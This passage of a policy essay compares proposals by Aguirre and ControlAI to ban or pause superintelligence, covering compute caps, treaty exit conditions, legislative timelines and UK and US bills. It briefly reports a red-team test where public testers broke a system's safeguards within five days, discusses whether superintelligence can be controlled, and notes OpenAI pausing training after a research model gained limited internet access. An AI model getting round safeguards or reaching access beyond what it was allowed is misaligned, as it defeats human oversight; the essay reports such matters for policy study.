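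Aguirre expects that over the next decade AI will spread and regulating existing powerful systems will become harder but more necessary. He also expects the caps to become harder to maintain as chips get cheaper, and says better algorithms may make them irrelevant or require tighter ones. He concludes that the plan would still give people "valuable time" and "crucial control over the process", but he doesn't say how much time. His account suggests that the caps would protect people less each year unless the agency kept adjusting them.

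Aguirre argues that people would lose little during an open-ended wait, which would make it easier to accept. He writes that people already have AI that competes with humans and don't need AI that they can't compete with. His limits would leave room for an enormous industry building AI and AI hardware for medicine, research and consumer products. Geoffrey Irving's view that businesses could keep finding new uses for existing AI for ten years supports this.

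This argument has two weak points. If the agency had to lower the caps to keep up with better algorithms, some useful tools might become illegal too, and people would lose more by waiting. The argument also leaves out benefits that only more powerful systems could provide. Aguirre thinks that tools can deliver much of the promised progress in medicine and science. Someone who expects superintelligence to cure diseases safely, and decades earlier than tools would, will think people lose a lot by waiting. The disagreement is about both how much tools can achieve and how likely superintelligence is to be safe.

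### The October 2025 statement

Aguirre's Future of Life Institute later built a public campaign around conditions for lifting a ban. Its one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before there is" broad scientific consensus that people will build it safely and controllably, as well as strong public buy-in. The statement has more than 71,000 signatures, about 5,000 of them from a petition with the same text by the campaign group Ekō.

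The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports that the signatories include five Nobel laureates, the two most cited scientists of all time, religious leaders, and political figures from the left and the right. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names the Duke of Sussex and Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, alongside Steve Bannon.

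Some details of the wording matter:

- **Minimum conditions:** "Not lifted before" means that both conditions are necessary. The signatories don't promise to support superintelligence once the world has met them.
- **Development, not release:** Bloomberg Law described a ban until people can deploy the technology safely, which could suggest that companies may build it in the meantime. The statement rules out building it. In a footnote to his policy chapter, Aguirre gives a reason for this choice. Once a company has built a system at great expense, it will be under heavy pressure to use it, and somebody may leak or steal it.
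- **No treatment of AGI:** The statement covers only superintelligence, while Aguirre's essay also restricts AGI.

The scientific condition differs from Aguirre's because scientists might broadly agree that a method is safe without a mathematical proof, or keep arguing even after one. They would also have to agree before anyone had built the system they were judging, so they would need strong theory or evidence from weaker systems that they trusted to carry over. This is close to what Miotti wants from a science of intelligence.

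The public condition is stricter than Aguirre's because it requires buy-in, while a global discussion can end in a refusal. According to *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, the institute's polling found 64% agreement with the statement's position and 5% support for the status quo. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports that a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborated the finding that 64% of Americans think nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

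The polls are good evidence that Americans find a conditional ban reasonable, but weaker evidence that they would accept its downsides, such as slower growth or the risk that China would go ahead. The statement also doesn't specify whose buy-in counts or how to measure it. Winning a referendum in every country, for example, would be much harder than getting a majority in an American poll.

### A date or a condition

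Arms-control treaties provide most of the evidence on how such agreements end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined several of them, along with environmental treaties, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole agreement once it had achieved its purpose. Their exit rules mainly cover countries that want to leave early. A ban that ends when scientists reach consensus would therefore be new.

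Finke then graded possible ways of relaxing an AI agreement, assuming that China and the members of NATO had signed a cap on training compute much like Aguirre's. Finke graded each method on accuracy (whether the trigger for relaxing the agreement tracks whether AI has become safe enough), verifiability (whether everyone can tell when the trigger has occurred), sovereignty (how much freedom each country keeps) and precedent (whether earlier treaties have used the method successfully).

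| How the limits end | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| After enough progress on safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No end condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| When a country withdraws over extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |

These grades are one researcher's judgement, but the trade-off between the first two rows is plausible. Anyone can check whether a date has passed, but that doesn't show whether AI is safe. Finke ranks accuracy first, assuming that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Both plans start from a similar level of fear, so they should use a condition rather than a date, as Aguirre's does. Less frightened governments might care more about keeping their freedom to leave.

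A fixed end date also changes how people behave before it arrives. Finke points out that developers who are confident that governments won't renew the limits can spend the last years preparing to expand, which might force governments to tighten the limits as the end approaches. As soon as the ban ended, companies with twenty years of better chips and algorithms could advance very quickly. The date would also give lobbyists an obvious time to press governments on renewal. This is a strong reason not to turn Miotti's twenty years into an expiry date.

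If the ban could be lifted only when a condition was met, companies would have a reason to pay for safety research, because success would reopen the market. They would also have a reason to meet the letter of the condition without its purpose, for example by advertising heavily if the condition were public buy-in. Finke also warns that a country or company that gained from the ban could work to keep it in place after safe development became possible.

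Choosing who judges the condition would therefore be a political fight. Finke considers a council of experts and finds that governments might reject its authority, since they could be more or less cautious than the council or weigh unemployment against catastrophic risk differently. Aguirre avoids some of this conflict by letting the signatories negotiate the caps with the agency. But if every signatory had to agree, one country could block a change that all the others considered safe.

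Whether a conditional ban would end at all depends on how hard the condition is to meet. Finke discusses several candidates:

- **Provable safety.** One research programme would extract the algorithms that a neural network has learned and prove that they obey a safety specification. Finke observes that many people in AI development treat provably safe systems as intractable. If they are right, a ban that waits for proof is permanent in practice.
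- **Resistance to attack.** Testers with good incentives try to make a system produce harmful output. In one test from 2025, they spent about 3,000 hours and none of them succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened a challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A government that had relied on the earlier result would have lifted the ban too soon.
- **Understanding the system's internals.** Researchers would list all the concepts a model uses and show that they explain its outputs. Nobody has agreed on an exact version of this test.

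Finke doesn't think any of these conditions would be sufficient alone. The conditions people could meet soonest are also the least reliable. Aguirre's example is one of the more demanding ones, so his plan comes close to a permanent ban for anyone who thinks proof is impossible. Finke cites Aguirre's writing from 2023 as an example of the view that some levels of AI should never be built, but by 2025 Aguirre had explicitly left the choice open.

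A treaty's stated duration is a poor guide to how long it lasts. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union had unlimited duration, but the United States withdrew in 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, although many members don't recognise it. The Biological Weapons Convention also has no end date, and no member has used its exit clause, but Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted a violation. This matters for both plans because countries would have far more to gain from breaking an AI agreement if they came to believe that superintelligence was safe and profitable.

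A treaty without an exit clause would be legally harder to leave. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty with no provision for ending or leaving it normally ends only when all the parties consent. A country might still claim that circumstances had fundamentally changed. Finke thinks this would most likely happen if an outside country had a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. Japan's exit from the Washington Naval Treaty shows how little the legal form counts once a major power wants to leave. The treaty had limited the size of warships since 1922, and the limits ended after Japan gave the required notice.

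A date can still be useful if it forces a decision instead of ending the ban. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. Finke recommends a similar fixed first term for AI, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for going further. A Narrow Path's twenty years could work the same way, as a deadline for governments to examine the science and decide what to do next.

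Whether the ban ends or continues by default at that point would matter more than the number of years. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, would expire unless both countries agreed to extend it. They extended it with two days left, but Russia later suspended its participation and the treaty has now run out. If an AI ban needed renewal in the same way, a quarrel between Washington and Beijing could end it. If the ban instead continued until both agreed to change it, it would stay legally in force, though either country could still break it.

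## Is it consistent to expect arrival in years and plan for decades?

Miotti and his colleagues think superintelligence could arrive as early as 2027, yet they want governments to delay it until at least the 2040s. Aguirre expects AGI within years and asks for a delay with no end date. A sceptic might object that if the technology is three years away, a programme of treaties and new science would come far too late, and that if there is time for one, the situation is not an emergency.

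A harder objection starts from the reasons for expecting superintelligence soon: progress is fast, known methods may be nearly enough to build it, and AI helps build better AI. If all of this is true, more and more people will be able to build superintelligence, and a ban will have to stop every one of them for decades. In that case, evidence that superintelligence is close is also evidence that a long halt is less likely to succeed.

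### What the forecasts assume

It is consistent to expect AGI within years and plan for decades, because both arrival estimates assume that nobody intervenes, and the plans are interventions. Aguirre repeats this condition several times. He writes that experts now disagree only about how many months or years AGI will take "if we stay on this course", and he calls its supposed inevitability "a choice masquerading as fate".

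The logic is clearer in symbols. Let A be the arrival date, H the start of the halt, L its length, and S the date when people know how to build such systems safely. The halt succeeds if

H < A and H + L ≥ S.

The arrival forecast determines how soon a halt must start, and the progress of safety science determines when it can end. Someone who expects arrival in 2030 and sufficient safety science in 2045 can therefore consistently ask for a halt that starts in 2028 and lasts twenty years.

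The two conditions would conflict if an early A meant an early S. That might happen, because AI good enough to speed up AI development should also speed up research on controlling it. AI companies hope to use each generation of models to help align the next. Aguirre thinks this can't work, and explains why with a story about a fern that wants to control General Motors. The fern charms a first-grader into looking after it, the child writes instructions for a second-grader, and so on up to the chief executive. Each handover may seem to succeed, but the company will end up serving the fern only as far as its executives and shareholders happen to care about ferns.

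The story assumes that nobody along the chain can check whether the next person is following the instructions. Researchers can test that assumption on real models, so it is too early to treat it as settled. Phase 0 would also weaken the link between A and S, because its rule against AI improving AI would slow the race and might take away some of safety researchers' best help.

A forecast of what would happen without a halt is hard to check once a halt has worked. If governments stopped large training runs in 2028 and nobody had built superintelligence by 2035, that wouldn't show whether the forecast had been right. Companies that wanted the ban lifted would say it had been wrong, and Aguirre's policy chapter doesn't explain how governments should answer them.

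### Quick measures first

A halt can start before the earliest expected arrival only if some measures are quick, so both plans begin with steps that one government can take alone.

In the example sequence in Keep the Future Human, the American government first asks companies to pause training runs above the cap, citing national security. The request would cover American companies and any others that do business in the United States or use American-made chips. It needs no vote in Congress, but Aguirre attaches no penalty to it, so compliance would depend on companies' goodwill or their fear of what the government might do next.

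Aguirre's other quick measure is liability law, since legislators can clarify it without writing detailed standards. He worries that strong regulation, which industry is sure to oppose, "may take more time than we have available". Liability could also start to deter companies before anyone sued.

Such a law could pass quickly and still be slow to change what companies do. Aguirre notes that lawsuits would take years and would probably end in fines too small to matter, so he adds personal liability and lets judges order a halt. Developers would also need to know what counts as a "weak", "narrow" or "passive" system before they could be sure of qualifying for ordinary liability, and he leaves those definitions to company consortia working with governments and non-profits. In the meantime, a cautious company might hold back, but one that expected AGI to make it immensely rich might go ahead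 and risk being sued.

Within about a year, the United States would require companies to register every training run above 10²⁵ FLOP. It could do this by executive order or through an existing agency. Chip makers would also have to add controls, partly by updating the software on chips already sold. Any closely connected cluster capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, roughly 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips, would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing. This is the first step that could physically stop a training run. By default the governor would be the company that sold the chips, though Aguirre allows for other arrangements.

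Executive measures are also quick to undo. A 2023 executive order required companies to register training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and the next administration rescinded it. Such measures can start a halt, but they can't be relied on to sustain one through several presidencies.

The two remaining steps, the agreement with China and other chip-making countries and the international agency, need other governments to take part. Data-centre operators would report their computing totals to the agency as well as to their own governments. Members would restrict exports of high-end hardware to countries that stayed out, and offer technical help to those that joined. Finally, the chips would report directly to the agency.

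Aguirre gives no dates for these international steps. In his example, the compute cap doesn't become law until the last of them. His main proposal is faster because it asks every country that hosts AI systems to impose the cap itself, which any country could do without waiting for a treaty.

ControlAI also puts national measures first. Its brief for policymakers in any country, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, suggests turning existing AI safety institutes into independent regulators, which should be quicker than creating new bodies. The regulators would license training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP and data centres above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, or about 100 H100s by Aguirre's conversion. They could withdraw licences, delete AI systems and pursue offenders criminally. Legislatures would have to grant these powers, so the plan would take longer to start than a presidential request, but a later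 government would find it harder to reverse.

Miotti argued on the Future of Life Institute podcast that everyone loses if somebody builds superintelligence now, so countries must first prevent that and deal with their rivalry afterwards.

The sequence answers the simple objection if the quick measures begin in time, which depends on politicians wanting them. Aguirre expects the necessary concern to come from either intense campaigning or a serious disaster caused by AI, and hopes it will be campaigning. If it takes a disaster, nobody can plan the date, and it could come too late.

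### Would a later arrival change the case?

Miotti told Docker on the podcast that the exact timeframe doesn't matter much. He said that even five to ten years is a tight deadline for governments. The world would be in serious trouble if superintelligence came in three years, he said, and without a plan it would still be in trouble if superintelligence came in fifteen. They agreed that timing matters, but not in a deep sense, because nobody knows how to understand and control such systems.

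This would make the disagreement among forecasters much less important, because a government could act without first deciding between 2027 and 2039. But the argument only works if the control problem is still unsolved when superintelligence arrives, at either date.

Miotti (2026) argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that AI's abilities are growing much faster than research on understanding and controlling it. He cites Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate that people understand perhaps 3% of what happens inside AI models. On the podcast, he said that even the companies don't expect their main training method at the time, which rewards answers that people rate highly, to work for superintelligence.

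This is good evidence for arrival in three years but weaker evidence for arrival in fifteen. Miotti believes a determined effort could lay the scientific foundations for safe transformative AI in less than twenty years. If superintelligence were fifteen years away, that effort might finish, or nearly finish, before then, even without a halt.

His best reply is that a technical solution isn't enough. Even if one company learned to control superintelligence, it couldn't stop a competitor or another country from building an uncontrolled one. This is a strong reason to start building regulators and international institutions whatever the date, but it doesn't show that a ban is always necessary, because if a safe method existed, governments could require everyone to use it instead.

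Aguirre's argument is more sweeping. He thinks the impossibility of controlling superintelligence "approaches a mathematical fact", and appeals to Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from the study of control systems. Roughly, a controller needs as many possible responses as the system it controls has ways of behaving. If superintelligence can't be controlled, extra years of research won't help, and the arrival date hardly matters.

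But the law doesn't prove this. A thermostat keeps a room warm without tracking every molecule of air, because it only has to control the temperature. People might likewise keep an AI system from doing a few specific things without following everything it does. Whether this would work on a system that was trying to get around them is still an open question. Aguirre himself hopes that a general intelligence built by completely different methods might have provable safety properties.

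Governments also can't use the argument from the unsolved problem to decide how much to give up. Registering training runs is a small burden, so it makes sense even if superintelligence is decades away. A ban on using AI to improve AI is a much larger burden. If the danger were thirty years away, that ban might hold back useful technology for most of that time without preventing anything.

Aguirre argues that if people wait until they can build AGI safely, almost everyone will still get the benefits, but if they rush, they could lose everything. He accepts that cures for diseases would take longer and calls this "a real cost". But about 60 million people die each year, so more than a billion would die during a twenty-year wait, and "almost everyone" is too generous. Waiting may still be right if the risk of catastrophe is high enough, but then the case for it depends on the size of that risk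 as well as on the problem being unsolved.

Docker suggested that some people would see institutions that can control what everyone on Earth may build as a kind of authoritarianism, and might prefer the risk of superintelligence. Miotti replied that people already can't build a nuclear weapon in their backyard, and are glad of it.

The comparison works as long as superintelligence needs an enormous data centre, which inspectors can watch without entering anyone's home. Miotti agreed that this could change. If technology as dangerous as nuclear weapons were in every house, he said, people would have to choose between far more surveillance and destruction. He would rather stop it from spreading now, while the controls can be light. So although he puts little weight on the arrival date, his argument implies that people could have to give up more privacy if the halt comes later.

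### If it is easy to build, it is hard to ban

Aguirre observes that nature usually limits technology by making it difficult. With AI, he writes, the main scientific problems are turning out to be easier than expected, so people will have to limit it themselves. In the same chapter, he is encouraged that powerful general AI requires huge computations, which are so difficult and expensive that in a sense "not doing them is easy". Both claims can be true today, because the methods are easy and the equipment is scarce. A long halt depends on the equipment staying scarce, or at least necessary for building such AI.

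Miotti doubts that it will. In his 2026 article, he expects better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips over the coming decade. He warns that within a few years, building superintelligence might take so few resources that monitoring becomes impossible, and that terrorists might eventually be able to build it. He concludes that governments must act before then.

The warning is a good reason to start early, but it is also a serious problem for a twenty-year ban. Suppose the ban began in 2028 and relied on finding data centres that use as much power as small cities. If Miotti's worry came true in the early 2030s, the ban would lose its main method of detection with more than fifteen years left to run. Starting early wouldn't by itself stop chips and algorithms from improving.

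One could also read this warning as conditional, since a ban would close some of the projects that now produce better algorithms. Aguirre's plan could instead speed up algorithmic progress. He expects companies under a cap to put their resources into improving smaller systems, and those improvements would help a cheater get more ability out of the same compute.

Miotti's main technical reply on the podcast is "breakout time", an idea from nuclear arms control. Governments would limit the size of each data centre as well as each training run, so that anyone who broke the rules would need years to finish a forbidden run or would have to smuggle in many more chips. The minimum time is the compute the run needs divided by the speed of the data centre. For a run of 10²⁷ FLOP to take ten years, for example, a data centre could perform at most about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, which is roughly 3,000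 H100s. If better methods cut the necessary compute by a factor of ten, the minimum time would fall from ten years to one.

Some of his rules don't depend on compute, such as the bans on self-improvement and escape, and the comparison with remote workers. These would help with licensed companies, whose models regulators can test, but would do much less about a hidden project, because regulators can't test a system they don't know about.

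The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, deals with the problem more directly. Its *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict dangerous AI research as well as the scale of training. If fewer people looked for efficient methods, the necessary compute would fall more slowly. However, governments would have to police what researchers study and publish, which is much more intrusive than inspecting data centres.

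Governments might also not want superintelligence. Aguirre admits that the world has a poor record of preventing major powers from developing technologies they strongly want. But he points out that no military has built an army of cloned or genetically engineered soldiers, although this is probably possible, because militaries have chosen not to. Miotti gives human cloning as a similar example. Because governments can make this kind of choice, Aguirre wants the United States and China each to decide independently against superintelligence before they negotiate. A government that believed superintelligence would overthrow it would have little reason to build it, however cheap it became.

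That reply covers governments, but not small groups that don't care about the danger. For the later years of a halt, when such groups might have the means, Aguirre proposes tighter compute caps or rules based on an AI system's abilities instead, and Miotti proposes heavier surveillance. Neither explains how these measures would find a project small enough to hide.

### How long can national rules last alone?

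Phase 0 also can't last twenty years unless Phase 1 brings other countries in. Aguirre notes that developers can usually get around a local prohibition by moving elsewhere. On the podcast, Miotti said that a country that limits its own AI companies might see others racing ahead, wonder why it is holding back, and find ways around its own rules as the pressure grows.

National rules therefore create another deadline. If they could last five years without international support, Phase 1 would have to be working within five years of the start of Phase 0. Miotti doesn't estimate how long they could last. Until an international system is in place, the halt remains urgent and the long-term part of the plan can't really begin. Aguirre's sequence has the same weakness, because the United States may lift its pause if other countries don't follow.

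The narrow supply chain for advanced chips could provide some extra time. Miotti notes that TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, and designs mostly from Nvidia. A few governments could refuse to sell chips to countries that stayed outside the ban. MIRI argues that a halt could work without worldwide adoption if a coalition controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing.

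Phase 0 therefore depends less on a complete treaty than it first appears. A ban in the United States alone would stop several of the leading companies, and export controls would slow those trying to catch up. But the advantage would shrink as China learned to make more of its own advanced chips, so a coalition without China would probably last only a limited time.

Miotti thinks that if negotiation failed, one country would have to force the others to stop, and forcing a nuclear power could mean nuclear war. This risk is a good reason to try cooperation first, but it doesn't make cooperation likely. Miotti concedes that there is little interest in it in Washington, but points out that people were once just as pessimistic about nuclear non-proliferation, yet nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

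The nuclear record is less reassuring for his plan than for nuclear policy. Several countries have acquired nuclear weapons since 1945 despite efforts to prevent it, and the world has survived because they haven't used them. Miotti thinks a single superintelligence could be enough to cause human extinction, so his system would have to detect every serious attempt to build one early enough for other countries to stop it, and keep doing so for at least twenty years.

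## Could the first measures be in force before the assumed arrival?

A halt has to begin before anyone builds the system it forbids, so both plans depend on how quickly governments can make rules. Governments have taken from under three weeks to more than eight years to make comparable rules.

### How long comparable rules have taken

Aguirre gives a timeline for one law, the European Union's AI Act, which sorts AI systems by risk and bans a few uses. He says it took about 3.5 years from proposal to taking effect, and uses this figure to answer people who think it is too early to regulate.

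The dates roughly support him. The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024, three years and three months later. The first prohibitions applied from February 2025 and the duties on developers of general-purpose models from August 2025, but the Commission could not fine those developers until August 2026, more than five years after it proposed the law.

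The Act also does much less than either plan would. Aguirre complains that it doesn't treat AGI or superintelligence as an unacceptable risk, restricts what companies may offer in Europe but not what they develop, and exempts military AI. A law that stopped the largest AI companies would meet more resistance.

The other cases in the table are mostly treaties, because both plans end in one.

| Rule | Starting point | In force | Time taken |
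|---|---|---|---|
| British ban on cloning babies | Court ruling, November 2001 | December 2001 | Under three weeks |
| EU AI Act | Commission's proposal, April 2021 | August 2024 | 3 years 3 months |
| International Atomic Energy Agency | Eisenhower's speech, December 1953 | July 1957 | 3 years 7 months |
| Biological Weapons Convention | British draft, July 1969 | March 1975 | 5 years 8 months |
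| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | UN resolution, December 1961 | March 1970 | 8 years 3 months |

Other starting points are possible, and earlier ones would make the treaties look slower. Ireland raised the idea of a non-proliferation agreement at the United Nations in 1958, and Britain first suggested a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1968.

Britain moved so fast on cloning because its government wanted the law and almost nobody opposed it. Ministers had assumed that an older law on embryo research already covered cloning. When a judge ruled that it didn't, they put a very short bill through Parliament that made it a crime to place a cloned embryo in a woman's womb. The banned act was easy to define, and no British company made money from it. A legislature can also ban a technology before it exists. Germany's embryo protection law forbade human cloning from 1991, six years before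 scientists announced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell.

The United States and the United Nations did worse. Hardly anyone there wanted cloned babies either, but they disagreed about whether a ban should also cover cloning embryos for research. The House of Representatives passed a ban on both in 2001, but some senators wanted to allow the research, and the Senate never passed a ban. France and Germany proposed a worldwide treaty the same year, and the same dispute reduced it to a non-binding declaration in 2005.

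A patchwork of national bans was enough for cloning, since a cloned baby in one country would not endanger people in another. The restraint over cloning that Miotti cites is encouraging evidence that people may choose to leave a technology alone, but it is not an example of the binding worldwide ban that superintelligence would need.

The faster treaties required less of their members. Eisenhower offered other countries help with civilian nuclear power, and the new International Atomic Energy Agency didn't require anyone to give up weapons. It began inspecting all the nuclear material in a country only under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This counts in favour of GUARD, the joint laboratory in A Narrow Path, because an institution that provides benefits may be quicker to set up than one that only forbids things. The Biological Weapons Convention did ban weapons, but President Nixon had already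 renounced them for the United States in November 1969, partly because American planners doubted their military value, and the negotiators left out inspections.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty comes closest to what the plans need, and it took the longest. Most countries had to agree to give up permanently a weapon that some of them wanted, and to let inspectors check. The United States and the Soviet Union also had to settle a dispute over whether West Germany could share control of nuclear weapons through NATO. An AI treaty would require a similar sacrifice, and China and the United States would likewise have to settle their rivalry first.

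### The plans measured against their own estimates

If a government had proposed a Phase 0 law in October 2024, when A Narrow Path came out, and had moved at the pace Aguirre gives for Europe, the law would take effect in April 2028. That is six months after the start of ControlAI's window for superintelligence and eleven and a half years before its end. The law would probably be in time, but it would be too late if superintelligence arrived at the start of the window, and that early date is what makes the plan urgent.

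At the same pace, a law started in March 2025, when Keep the Future Human appeared, would take effect in September 2028. Aguirre's forecasters put the date by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving between early 2027 and early 2030, depending on the definition, so the law would have a roughly even chance of coming first.

ControlAI gives no probabilities within its window, so estimating the chance that a measure is in time requires an assumption. The simplest, used here for illustration only, is that superintelligence is equally likely to arrive at any time between three and fifteen years after October 2024. A measure that takes effect T years after October 2024, where T is between 3 and 15, then has a probability of (15 − T) / 12 of being in time. The table applies this formula to measures begun in October 2024 and in December 2026.

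| Time needed | Begun October 2024 | Chance of being in time | Begun December 2026 | Chance of being in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | October 2025 | 100% | December 2027 | 99% |
| 3.5 years | April 2028 | 96% | June 2030 | 78% |
| 5 years | October 2029 | 83% | December 2031 | 65% |
| 10 years | October 2034 | 42% | December 2036 | 24% |

On this assumption, each further year of delay lowers the chance that a measure is in force in time by about eight percentage points. Delay therefore matters but rarely decides the outcome, and a measure begun in late 2026 that takes five years would still be more likely than not to make it in time.

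The table is probably too optimistic for someone who shares the concerns behind the plans. Forecasters who expect superintelligence in the late 2020s would put much more of the probability in the first few years, too early for an ordinary law to be in force. Phase 0 also has to take effect in every country with a leading developer, so its start date depends on the slowest country. If the United States needed 3.5 years and China needed ten, the last row of the table would apply.

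Executive action could be much faster, though it may not last. The 2023 executive order on AI gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports on the largest training runs, but the order was revoked less than fifteen months after it was issued.

### The campaign for Phase 0

ControlAI's main effort since publishing A Narrow Path has been a campaign called the Direct Institutional Plan. It first drafts policies against superintelligence and the abilities that lead to it, such as automated AI research and hacking. These policies broadly match Phase 0 of A Narrow Path. The campaign then briefs everyone with a part in democratic decisions, including lawmakers, officials and journalists, and tries to persuade them to take a position.

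The campaign started in Britain, where more than 20 MPs and peers backed it in under three months, over a third of those ControlAI had briefed. ControlAI (2026) reported that by January 2026, with a staff of fewer than fifteen, it had more than 110 supporters in Parliament and about half of those it briefed were signing up. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, put the total at more than 125 in late July.

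That is a good result for a small organisation, but it is less than a tenth of the members of the two Houses. The total grew more slowly in 2026, perhaps because ControlAI was expanding elsewhere. By March 2026, ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers across several countries, as well as more than 90 congressional offices in Washington. The conversion rate may not hold for other politicians, since those who agree to a meeting about extinction are probably more open to the message than those who don't reply.

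The statement that the British lawmakers support is also milder than Phase 0. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* describes superintelligence as a threat to national and global security and asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI. Someone could sign it and still oppose a twenty-year halt. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who leads the campaign in Parliament, told Ahmed that success would mean formal recognition of the threat, guardrails, and serious investment in Britain's own AI, but she did not list a prohibition.

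In Canada, ControlAI's work led to parliamentary hearings at which both Miotti and Aguirre testified. In the United States, ControlAI says it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025, though this doesn't show how many of them agree with it. ControlAI refuses to support moratoriums on building AI data centres because it says they don't address the extinction risk. Local campaigns against data centres may slow some companies, but by ControlAI's own standard they are not steps toward its plan.

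### The bills

Two British proposals went further than the statement. The earlier one, ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, would amend a cybersecurity bill to let a minister order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. More than ten MPs from different parties supported it. This power might stop a disaster in progress, but it would not limit what companies could build before an emergency.

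The later bill is much closer to Phase 0. In September 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the bill would make developing superintelligence a crime, restrict the steps leading to it, and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban. The first clause of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* sets the aim of preventing development within the United Kingdom. A UK ban would matter beyond Britain because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

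The bill defines a forbidden system as one that could harm national security by getting around or disabling human authorities. This avoids an argument over what intelligence is, but regulators would have to judge whether a system has this ability before it is finished. Miotti's science of intelligence is meant to solve that problem.

Sobel's bill almost certainly won't become law in this form. He introduced it as a private member's bill, and such bills get little parliamentary time and rarely pass without ministers' help. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported on the day Sobel presented the bill that the government would not support it but was exploring narrower measures on national security. Sobel argued that the bill would still force ministers to face the issue, and that Britain should use its 2027 chairmanship of the G20 group of large economies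 to press for international rules.

The American bill is broader. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and published it on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. It would also require companies to get the department's approval before deploying advanced systems, and direct the government to seek international agreements.

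The bill would impose up to 20 years in prison on individuals and a "corporate death penalty" on companies, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office. It would also ban AI with "precursor" traits. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) gives examples, including AI that can help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive people or modify its own functions. The ban on AI that can modify its own functions overlaps with A Narrow Path's rule against AI improving AI.

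The bill's definition of superintelligence could lose it votes. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That is much closer to Aguirre's AGI than to his superintelligence, and some companies might already be selling such a system. Axios's *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that on the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its Astra model and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might qualify as AGI. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems. Even so, a politician who wants to stop superintelligence but keep today's models has a reason to vote against it, and disagreements of this kind stalled the American cloning ban.

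The politics are also unfavourable. Fortune's *'It doesn't take a genius to say, "slow it down"'* (2026), a report by the Associated Press, described the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, which had struggled to agree on much weaker AI rules. President Trump told the United Nations the same week that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever won the race would win outright. Even the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on these risks, praised the sponsors but called for a more measured approach.

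More surprisingly, several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a researcher in OpenAI's safety systems group and a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself. Their endorsements make it harder to argue that only outsiders who misunderstand AI want a ban, though they don't change the votes in Congress.

Bills that the US Congress hasn't passed lapse when a new Congress begins, next in January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to start again. In November 2026 Casar told *Reason* magazine that a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI was a priority for the next Congress. This ban would drop most of the bill but keep a rule that Miotti considers foundational, and it might avoid the dispute over the definition of superintelligence.

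### What the companies did

Sanders's office quoted promises about halting that AI companies had made before any of these bills existed. Anthropic committed in 2023 to pause scaling, or delay releasing new models, if the technology advanced faster than its safeguards. OpenAI and Meta said in 2025 that they would halt development in similar circumstances. The office said that none of the three had taken meaningful steps to back up these promises.

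That was a little unfair to OpenAI, which had announced on 18 August 2026 a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

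OpenAI's pauses are evidence that a leading developer can stop large training runs at short notice and survive commercially. But OpenAI decided when each pause began and ended, and used both to fix its own security. The pauses didn't bind its competitors, and the second lasted eleven days.

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Brockman went further, The Next Web reported. They proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that no one pass a limit without adequate safeguards. They suggested measuring ability by "perplexity", a score for how well a model predicts text. They also said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

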